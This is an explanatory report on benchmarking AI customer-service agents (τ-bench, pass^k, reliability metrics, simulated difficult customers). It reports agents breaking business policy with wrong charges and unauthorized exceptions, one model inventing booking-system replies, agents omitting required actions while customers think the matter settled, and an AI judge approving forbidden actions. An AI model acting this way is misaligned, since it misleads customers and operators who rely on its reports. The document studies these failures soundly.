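# How reliably AI agents serve customers and patients who do not behave as tests assume

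## Service agents, their standard tests and the users those tests leave out

A service agent is an AI system that converses with customers or patients and can read or change their records. Companies use service agents to rebook flights, refund orders and repair phone lines, and health services use them to arrange care. Engineers build each agent by connecting a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, to the organization's records. Developers compare agents mainly through automated tests in which a second language model plays the customer. This simulated user is usually cooperative, meaning that it states its need clearly, gives the details the agent asks for, and stays patient and on topic. Real customers often don't behave this way, so a high test score does not by itself show how well an agent serves them.

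### From a request to a changed record

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard test for service agents (τ is the Greek letter tau, for "tool, agent, user"). The paper illustrates the test with a request like that of a traveller with a basic-economy ticket who asks an airline for a later flight. The agent receives the traveller's message, along with a policy (the written rules of the business, which the agent must follow) and a set of tools (functions the agent can call), neither of which the traveller sees. The τ-bench airline has 13 tools. Five look up information, such as a reservation or the direct flights between two cities. Two others are a calculator and a hand-off, which transfers the conversation to a human worker. The remaining six perform write actions, meaning tool calls that change a record. They let the agent book or cancel a reservation, issue a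 travel certificate, or change the flights, bags or passengers on a booking.

The agent first asks for the customer and reservation numbers to identify the booking. A lookup returns the flights, the passengers and the cabin class. The agent checks the policy, which does not allow changes to basic-economy flights, so it refuses the change and proposes cancelling the booking and buying a new one. If the traveller is interested, the agent searches for later flights, states the times and the price, and asks for a clear yes. It then performs two write actions, a cancellation and a booking. For the booking, it must fill in the flight, the payment method and the number of bags. When the conversation ends, the database holds one cancelled reservation and one new one.

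Software catches some of an agent's mistakes. If the agent enters a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the booking tool does not check the bag charge. The free allowance depends on the traveller's membership tier and cabin, yet the tool accepts whatever number the agent supplies. Mistakes in write actions can also be hard to undo. In the online shop that forms the other half of τ-bench, the agent can exchange items from a delivered order only once. Yao and colleagues describe a customer who wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The agent exchanged one immediately, so the customer could no longer exchange the second. Like most real customers, this one had approved the first exchange without knowing the rule.

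### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues built the test at Sierra, a company that develops customer-service agents. It simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. Each task starts from an instruction that only the simulated user receives. In one, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also described as in debt, sad and very brief. A language model (GPT-4 in the original test) improvises her side of the conversation from this instruction. It receives the agent's messages but not the tool calls, and it ends the conversation when the matter appears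 settled.

A program then compares the final database with an end state that the test's builders fixed in advance. For Mei Davis, the only correct write action is to return the water bottle and refund one particular credit card. The agent's messages must also contain 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts she asked about. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that makes the right refund but omits one figure scores 0, however the conversation went. The success rate, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts that score 1.

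This scoring is fast and needs no human judgment, but Yao and colleagues themselves point out that it can miss policy violations. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and still earns full marks.

In the first results, which are now out of date, GPT-4o did best of the twelve models compared, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures in the shop. In 55% the agent had given wrong information or filled in a tool call wrongly, in 25% it had taken the wrong type of action under the policy, and in 19% it had dealt with only part of a request. When they withheld the policy from the agent, its success rate in the shop fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had been relying mostly on common sense there. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, the rate fell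 from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### Later versions and current scores

Sierra's researchers have extended the test twice. τ²-bench came out in June 2025, according to the *news* page of Victor Barres, one of its developers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *MUA-RL* that τ²-bench kept the shop and the airline, with revised tools and stricter scoring, and added a telecom company where the customer also has tools. In the telecom tasks, the agent has to guide the customer through part of repairing a fault.

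τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with a bank and with spoken calls. In the bank, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement gives the example of a disputed card payment: the agent may have to work out which dispute policy applies, block the card, register the dispute and credit the customer provisionally, and it has to take these steps in the right sequence. The spoken version adds noise, accents and interruptions, and agents do markedly worse on it than in typed conversation.

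The best agents complete almost all of the telecom tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing firm, listed two models, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, at 99.1% in late 2026. In 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had trained specially for such conversations reached 28.3%. On the retail tasks, the best published score in August 2026 was 91.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, which collects scores from other sources. The airline results are harder to summarise because 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in the answer key or the task description, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks. On the other 26 tasks, the top-ranked agent in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* succeeded in 83.1% of attempts.

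Agents still struggle with banking tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of about 25.5% for the strongest models at its release. By May the best score had risen to 37.4%, and in late 2026 Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, less than a point ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Search is only part of the difficulty, because success at launch rose only to 40% when Sierra gave an agent exactly the documents it needed.

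The banking test's figures warrant caution because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a corrected version in August. The earlier grader had misjudged some conversations that went off course and then recovered. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, also lists the telecom and banking tests as legacy evaluations, so the rankings may not include the newest models.

### What an average hides

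All of these figures are averages over tasks, and two agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits programmers, who can discard bad drafts, but not an airline that can't undo a wrong cancellation.

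To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

pass^k = the mean over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent completes a task in six of eight runs. Eight runs form 28 pairs, and in 15 of these both runs succeeded, so the task contributes 15/28, or about 54%, to pass^2. It contributes nothing to pass^8, since the only group of eight includes the two failures.

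Three imaginary agents, each with an average of 75%, show how much the measure can reveal. The values assume that separate attempts are independent.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 75% of tasks and never the others | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always solves half the tasks, and solves the other half on 50% of attempts | 75% | 62.5% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
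| Solves every task on 75% of attempts | 75% | 56.3% | 31.6% | 10.0% |

If customers bring all these tasks equally often, each agent fails a quarter of them. The first agent fails only on certain kinds of request, which the business can identify and send to human workers. The third agent may fail on any request, including one it handled correctly an hour earlier, so a successful trial run is little help in predicting how it will serve the next customer.

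Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o averaged 61% in the shop, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and many others only sometimes.

The problem persists in much newer models. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 workflows from businesses including shops, hotels and car insurers. Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% on single attempts to 47.5% at pass^20, and Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. The gap between the two models therefore widened from about 9 points to about 30, which a buyer comparing only single-attempt averages would miss. Guy also found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid write actions, so a customer in a live service could leave the conversation believing that the matter was settled. Rankings can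 also change with the measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which covers data analysis rather than customer service, Inkling 2 Small leads on single attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads at pass^5.

A high pass^k is still weak evidence that an agent can handle difficult customers. In τ-bench, every repetition uses the same hidden instruction, so the simulated customer has the same need and temperament each time. Only the wording varies, because the language model playing the customer writes new messages in each run. Pass^8 for the Mei Davis task is the chance that the agent serves Mei Davis correctly in all eight runs. It does not measure how the agent would serve eight different people with her problem, one of whom might well never mention the office chair.

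### Five kinds of non-ideal input

Non-ideal input comes from a legitimate user who does not intend to attack the system but whose words or voice differ from the cooperative user's. There are five kinds, which the traveller with the basic-economy ticket can illustrate.

| Kind | Typical departures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Impatience, scepticism | "Third time I'm asking. Can you even do this?" |
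| Content | Vague, incomplete or contradictory statements | "Put me on the later one", on a day with two later flights |
| Scope | Off-topic remarks, requests the agent cannot grant | The traveller also wants the agent to book a hotel |
| Language | Dialect, a second language, typing errors | "pls chnage my fligth for tmrw" |
| Channel | Noise, interruption, a bad connection | A passing train drowns out the "yes" to the cancellation |

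These kinds put different steps of the work at risk. Vague content leads to a wrong value in a tool call, such as the wrong flight. An impatient customer may push an agent into skipping the confirmation, or may leave before the new booking is complete. Requests outside the agent's scope test whether it follows the policy and hands off in time. Channel problems can stop a conversation before it gets started. Sierra describes callers who spell out a confirmation code but fail the identity check because the agent mishears one letter. A single call can combine several kinds, as when an angry traveller on a station platform shouts half a booking number and hangs up.

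The standard tests include some of this behaviour. Mei Davis is sad and brief, and the simulated callers in the spoken version of τ³-bench interrupt. But one mention of sadness in 115 instructions is not enough to show how much it worsens the agent's performance. To measure that, a tester has to run the same task with and without the behaviour and compare the results.

Deliberate attacks are a separate subject. Someone who impersonates another passenger to get a refund, or types hidden commands to override the policy, wants the agent to fail, while even a rude traveller demanding an exception to the fare rules does not. The two may use similar words, and an agent that gives in to one may give in to the other. They need different remedies because a business wants to stop the attacker but still has to serve the angry customer.

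### Why test builders choose cooperative users

Cost is one reason standard tests leave out some kinds of user. In 2024, each shop task cost Yao and colleagues $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user, so one pass through all 115 tasks would cost about $70 and eight passes about $560. Testing six types of customer instead of one would raise that to nearly $3,400 for every agent compared. Cost matters much less now, because the cheapest models on the telecom leaderboard cost so little per task that the figure rounds to zero. Human labour is still an obstacle, though. Yao and colleagues wrote and checked their tasks by hand, which they describe as difficult because it takes a close understanding of both the business rules and the agents.

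Builders also want a test they can repeat. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with one model to check the task for faults. No human volunteer could play the same customer 40 times in the same way, and a simulated user with changeable moods would make the results vary more. Developers would then need many more runs to tell whether a new agent was better than the old one or the difference was luck.

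The most important reason is that the program that scores τ-bench accepts only one final database, so the hidden instruction has to settle everything that could affect it. If the instruction did not name a payment method, the simulated user might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and one of two good conversations would count as a failure. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a first version of each instruction, read the conversation, and revised the instruction until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. When they examined 40 failed conversations in the shop, they traced four to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, and repaired those instructions. This was the right decision for a test that has to score agents fairly, but it meant treating the vagueness of ordinary customers as a defect and removing it.

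They were aware of the tension. In their discussion they argue that a simulated user with gaps in its knowledge or reasoning resembles many real people, and that agents should be able to cope with both. Only tests with real people can show how closely simulated users resemble them in other respects.

The choice of simulated user can affect how agents learn as well as how they score. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on τ-bench's 165 tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer and a reward only for completing the task. An agent trained this way practices with customers whose instructions already contain everything it needs. Its skill may not carry over to customers who leave things out, and a score on the same type of test cannot show whether it does.

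Instead of checking for a fixed end state, a tester could have a language model read and judge each conversation. Live services already rely on this method, since nobody has written down the correct outcome for a real customer in advance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two approaches over 2,160 conversations from the shop and airline of τ²-bench. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the end-state score in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 conversations the agent had made a write action that the policy forbade, and the judge approved at least ten of them. A simple rule that checked whether a write action should have occurred, and whether one had, caught all 11.

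This makes the fixed end state hard to give up, and it limits which departures from the cooperative user are easy to test. The easiest are those that leave the correct outcome unchanged, such as repeating the same task or rewording the request.

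## Repeated runs and reworded requests

Running the same request twice doesn't change the cooperative user that tests assume, and rewording the request changes that user only slightly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

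The researchers tested agents on the airline tasks in τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that a general assistant answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form, then attempted five paraphrases of it written by GPT-4o. Two further conditions kept the original request but changed how the tools responded. In one, some calls failed with a timeout or a server error. In the other, the format of the data changed, so that a departure time arrived as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

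A model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters its choice of words. The researchers set it to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but the runs still differed. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the provider's servers are, can change a model's output. A business therefore can't guarantee that identical requests will be treated the same just by setting the temperature to zero.

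### Four dimensions and three formulas

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. Robustness, as elsewhere in this field, is how much of its success it keeps when conditions change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its actual results. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because good scores on the others could hide a rare disaster.

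The central measure of consistency compares outcomes. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, then

outcome consistency = the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)².

Suppose an airline agent receives the same valid refund request five times and approves it three times. Then p is 0.6 and the task scores 0.2² = 0.04, close to the minimum of 0, which an even split would score. An agent that wrongly refuses all five times scores 1, because the formula measures only how consistently the agent gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

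An earlier version of the consistency formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, according to the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The current formula gives 0.36 to a task solved in four runs out of five. Consistency figures from the preprint, some of which are still online, are therefore too low.

Prompt robustness compares success on the paraphrases with success on the original wording:

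prompt robustness = min(success rate on paraphrases / success rate on originals, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85, which is the same as a relative drop of 15%.

The safety score multiplies frequency by severity:

safety = 1 − (share of conversations with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A conversation's severity is that of its worst violation, which counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. If an agent breaks a rule in 5 of 100 conversations and the average severity of those five is 0.6, its safety score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.97. An agent with high-severity violations in 3 of 100 conversations, or low-severity violations in 12, would also score 0.97, so a business needs to look at both how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are.

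These dimensions leave out what happens after a mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on outside records or retain memory.

### Results on the airline tasks

The dashboard gives figures for individual models on the 26 airline tasks that remained after an audit. The figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its pages for GPT-5.2, Claude 3 Haiku and Google's models.

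| Model (release) | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Tool-fault robustness | Conversations without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 94% |
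| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 97% |

These numbers fit three runs per task rather than the paper's five. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three attempts on each of 26 tasks. If each task was run three times, the consistency scores imply that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. GPT-5.5's success rate was 19 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but it had only one fewer task with mixed results.

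Rabanser and colleagues report the same pattern across all 15 models. Over 24 months, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

Part of this lag comes from the way the scores work. Claude 3 Haiku has a consistency of 0.76 because it fails most tasks every time, and its prompt robustness is perfect because paraphrasing did not lower its 20.5% success rate. Weak agents can therefore score high, which leaves stronger ones little room to improve. Customers are better off than the reliability trend alone suggests. GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, against 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2. But for about five of the 26 tasks, a single run would still not reliably predict the result of another.

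The sample is small. One task is worth almost four points, so the table can't rank the three newest models against each other.

Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. The order can matter in customer service. An agent that cancels the old flight before checking for seats on the new one may leave the traveller with neither. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

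### Tool faults and paraphrases

Most agents coped well when tools failed or data formats changed. Their performance differed more when requests were reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive because rewording a request does not change its meaning.

In τ-bench, the simulated user receives the paraphrase and is told to keep writing in the same style, so the agent sees the new wording in the customer's messages. For the main results, GPT-4o reworded the requests to imitate the way people type, with lower-case letters, abbreviations, small typing errors and unfinished sentences, and was told to preserve every piece of information. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, while several lost much more on GAIA, probably because an airline agent has only a few sensible tool calls to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. Still,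 Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.84 corresponds to a fall from 82% to about 69%.

Some of that loss may come from the paraphrases rather than the agents. The researchers removed very short paraphrases but do not describe checking that the rest kept their original meaning. In one of their examples, which is reworded more heavily than the requests used for the main results, a traveller's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer says that the bags are checked. An agent could interpret that request reasonably, charge for the wrong number of checked bags, and fail the task.

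The tool faults were milder than the 20% interruption rate suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test software automatically retries each interrupted call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive tries. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of its calls. The new writing style, by contrast, affects the whole conversation. The results therefore don't establish that agents handle a broken booking system better than a badly typed message. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their faults and format changes cover only a small part of what happens in live services.

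They also tested each disturbance separately, but a real customer may type carelessly while the booking system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes a score, R(k, ε, λ), based on the number of repetitions (k), the strength of the rewording (ε) and the rate of tool faults (λ). A tester can then see whether two small disturbances together do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Like τ-bench, it judges a run by the end state rather than by what the agent says.

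### Broken rules

An agent can complete a task and still break the rules, so Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check the airline conversations for violations. The rules covered unauthorized changes to records, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and exceptions the policy does not allow, including those made in response to an emotional appeal.

Newer models broke these rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke them in 64% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 6% (five of 78). Most violations were of low or medium severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity was 0.6, which under the paper's weights means that one or two of the five were rated high.

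Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. This is consistent with the design of the airline's booking tool, which does not check the bag charge. A customer who receives a new ticket and a polite confirmation may never realize that the bag should have been free.

The violation counts depend on GPT-4o's judgments. The language model judge in Im's comparison approved nearly all the forbidden write actions, so GPT-4o may well have missed some violations here too. It may also have flagged acceptable behaviour, and Rabanser and colleagues list human validation as future work. Judging errors could easily explain the difference between 94% and 97% of conversations without a violation, but not the difference between 64% and 6%.

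An agent that recognized its own doubtful cases could hand them off. To test whether agents recognize them, the researchers asked each agent after the conversation how confident it was, then measured how often a successful attempt received a higher confidence than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.5 reached 0.72, but Gemini 3.5 Flash reached only 0.52 despite a slightly higher success rate. Confidence stated after the conversation also comes too late to stop a wrong refund. A live service would need a usable warning before the write action, which is harder to provide and which this test did not measure.

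### Errors in the answer key

All τ-bench scores depend on the predefined end states being correct. In *SABER*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) checked the 50 airline tasks and found errors in 24. Princeton lists several types of error. Some answer keys contain wrong passenger details. Others require actions that the airline's policy prohibits, such as cancelling a flight that is not eligible for cancellation or issuing a travel certificate to a customer who does not qualify. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, and some ask for changes to flights on dates that have passed.

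Success rates rise considerably without the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting completed 51.6% of attempts on the full set, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks, according to the matching page for the clean set. This implies that it passed only about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.8% to 71.8%. Measured calibration also improved, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident in a correct action look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

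Errors in the original airline tasks affect every study that uses them. The reported success rates underestimate what agents can do, and some of the successes are suspect because when the answer key requires a forbidden cancellation, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Training on such tasks, as Zhao and colleagues did, could also teach agents to break the policy.

Tasks that no agent can pass also make the effect of difficult customers look smaller, because agents fail those tasks with easy customers too. If difficult customers lowered an agent's score by 20 points on the 26 sound tasks and made no difference on the other 24, its score on the full set would fall by only 20 × 26/50 = 10.4 points. The relative drop is less affected, because the faulty tasks also lower the starting score. Ambiguous tasks can distort both the absolute and the relative drop, since a change in the customer's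 wording may make an agent more or less likely to choose the interpretation used in the answer key.

### Whether capability is enough

Agents that sometimes fail can have equal success rates but differ greatly in reliability, as pass^k also shows, so reliability needs to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need this separate measurement, because it would always be consistent and always be right to be confident. But they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder tests.

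An agent with an overall success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. At the 99.1% that the leading agents reach on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, this minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little to what the success rate already shows. At 80% the minimum is 0.36. At 51.3%, the leading score on the banking tasks, it is practically 0, so readers can infer almost nothing about consistency from the success rate.

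There is no such minimum for paraphrases, because an agent could solve every task in its original wording and still fail when the wording changes. The three newest models in the table have success rates within three points of each other, but their prompt robustness ranges from 0.84 to 1.00. The sample is small, but a buyer still has no reason to assume that the models handle reworded requests equally well.

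Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, and that consistency is the main exception. An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but a service agent's refund takes effect without review. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for an agent that acts alone.

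### Requests revealed piece by piece

The paraphrases keep all the information in the request, but customers often supply it a piece at a time, mentioning the flight first and the bags only after the agent has quoted a price. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces called shards. They had a simulated user reveal at most one shard per turn, and compared the results with those for the same task given in a single message.

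Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, and average performance fell from around 90% to around 65%, according to the summary in The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*. The drop was similar for the small Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then among the strongest models. Most of the decline was in reliability, as the models' better runs remained fairly good but the gap between their better and worse runs widened sharply. The researchers attribute much of this to models attempting a full answer before they have all the details and then relying too heavily on that attempt.

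Eight parts would be a lot for an ordinary request, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their design can seem unrealistic or even adversarial. They therefore made seven versions of each of 31 instructions, split into two to eight parts. Both models in this experiment became much less reliable when an instruction was split into only two parts, so a customer doesn't have to be especially disorganized to cause the problem.

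The size of the drop may not carry over to current service agents. The tasks were mostly writing code or solving mathematical problems, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A service agent also has a policy that lists which details to collect. τ-bench's simulated users already give their information over several turns, so scores on that test already include some of the drop. But acting too early can do more harm in customer service. A model that writes code too early can produce a second draft, whereas the τ-bench shop allows only one exchange per order.

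## Simulated customers scripted to be difficult

To study customers who are impatient or go off topic, researchers script the simulated user to be difficult in one particular way, leave the task and its correct outcome unchanged, and compare the agent's success rate with its rate for a cooperative user. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for four kinds of behaviour and also traced how the agents went wrong. They presented their paper, *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

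### Four behaviours and their triggers

The researchers drew the behaviours from marketing studies of difficult customers and from logs of real conversations with chatbots.

Some customers ask for things the service can't provide, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool has no seat option. Before the conversation starts, a language model reads the list of tools and the customer's goal, then adds three requests that fit the goal but that no tool can fulfil. The agent can still fulfil the original request, so it should do that and decline the extras.

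Digressing customers mix small talk into their requests. The simulator picks a random persona, writes a question, opinion or anecdote that fits the persona, and merges it with the message a cooperative customer would have sent. If the agent ignores the small talk, the customer complains.

Impatient customers lose their temper when the agent reports that it can't do something, or when they have supplied every detail and the task is still unfinished. They may insult the agent, threaten legal action or bad publicity, or urge it to hurry. Each further trigger makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays sarcastic to the end. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation, so an agent that follows the policy can set off an outburst.

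Incomplete messages are either very short ("Book train, 2") or sent before they are finished ("I want to res"). The simulator models the short ones on real chat logs and creates the unfinished ones by cutting a normal message at a random point.

The customer's impatience and complaints depend partly on what the agent does, so a clumsy agent faces a more difficult customer than a skilful agent does. This is realistic, but it means the five agents in the experiment did not all face the same amount of anger.

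### Checking that the customer gave every detail

An agent shouldn't be blamed for a wrong booking if a rambling customer never mentioned the travel date. Shim and colleagues therefore divide each task's instruction into separate pieces of information, and a language model tracks which ones the customer has conveyed. Anything lost when a message is cut short doesn't count as conveyed. If the customer tries to end the conversation with pieces still missing, the simulator adds them to the customer's closing message. Another check stops the customer from leaving right after saying "please go ahead", before the agent can act.

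After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks goal alignment, meaning that the customer gave the agent everything it needed for the task. The researchers rerun any conversation that fails. In one set of 1,230 conversations, 37 failed, and few if any of those lacked something essential. The checker was wrong about 18 of them, for example because the customer had said "Wi-Fi" and the instruction said "internet". In ten others, the customer left out a fallback plan that never became relevant, and in the remaining nine, the customer left out background remarks, such as an interest in gaming.

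The check shows that the agent received each detail, but not that it received it in time. The τ-bench shop allows only one exchange per order, so an item mentioned in the customer's last message may come too late to be included. The agent could have avoided this by first asking whether the customer wanted to exchange anything else.

### Results

The experiment used 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and 157 of the 165 tasks in τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task four times with each type of customer, and had 30 steps (tool calls or messages) to finish. GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. The table gives success rates in per cent.

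| Agent | Test | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
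| Llama 3.1 70B | τ-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | τ-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Digression caused the largest average relative drop, 29.1% over the ten rows, compared with about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable requests and 11% for impatience. Weak agents have a large influence on these averages because a small drop in points is a large share of a low score. GPT-4.1-nano's fall from 12.0% to 6.8%, for example, is only about five percentage points but a relative drop of 43%. Digression lowered scores by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

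GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five, coped best. On τ-bench, its score fell from 45.5% to 39.5% with digressing customers and hardly changed with impatient ones. Each τ-bench figure is based on 628 conversations, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance, as could the two apparent improvements in the table. When the researchers repeated the test with a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4.1-nano's apparent improvement with impatient customers became a fall of three points.

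The τ-bench figures probably understate how many points agents lose with difficult customers, because the experiment used the original airline tasks, nearly half of which have known faults. MultiWOZ's limitation is that its bookings are simple enough for GPT-4.1-mini to complete 93% of them with a cooperative customer.

### How the agents failed

In MultiWOZ, agents must call helper functions to learn which tools exist and how they work, whereas τ-bench puts all the documentation in the agent's instructions. When customers asked for something unavailable, several agents looked up the same documentation again instead of declining. GPT-4.1-mini's repeated look-ups rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per conversation. Each look-up uses a step, and GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 26% of these conversations, compared with 15% with cooperative customers.

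Qwen3-235B seldom repeated a look-up, but it invented replies from the booking system. It did this an average of 0.33 times per conversation with cooperative customers and 1.13 times with customers who asked for something unavailable, and its success rate fell by 15 points. In a live service, such a customer could be given a reference number for a booking that doesn't exist.

When customers sent incomplete messages, agents more often invented parameters, filling in fields the tool does not have. Qwen3-30B did so 6.4 times per conversation, up from 4.8. The error hardly occurred in τ-bench, which supports the researchers' explanation that agents were guessing how to use tools whose documentation they had not loaded. Incomplete messages were not the only cause, since GPT-4.1-mini invented slightly more parameters when customers digressed than when they sent incomplete messages. Software can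 reject an unknown field, so this error is more likely to waste time than to corrupt a record.

Agents apologized much more often to impatient customers. In MultiWOZ, the share of messages containing an apology rose from 1% to 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 16% to 35% for Llama. Shim and colleagues argue that apologies use up steps and delay the task, which makes customers angrier. This fits the result for Llama, which lost 15 points, but GPT-4.1-nano apologized just as often and lost no points under the 30-step limit.

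Small talk led agents to leave out the central step of the task. In 628 τ-bench conversations with digressing customers, GPT-4.1-mini omitted a required write action 243 times, compared with 176 times with cooperative customers. It made fewer write actions with wrong details, 105 compared with 126. A missing refund is usually easier to correct than a wrong one, but only if the customer notices, and a customer who has just had a pleasant chat may assume the agent has dealt with everything.

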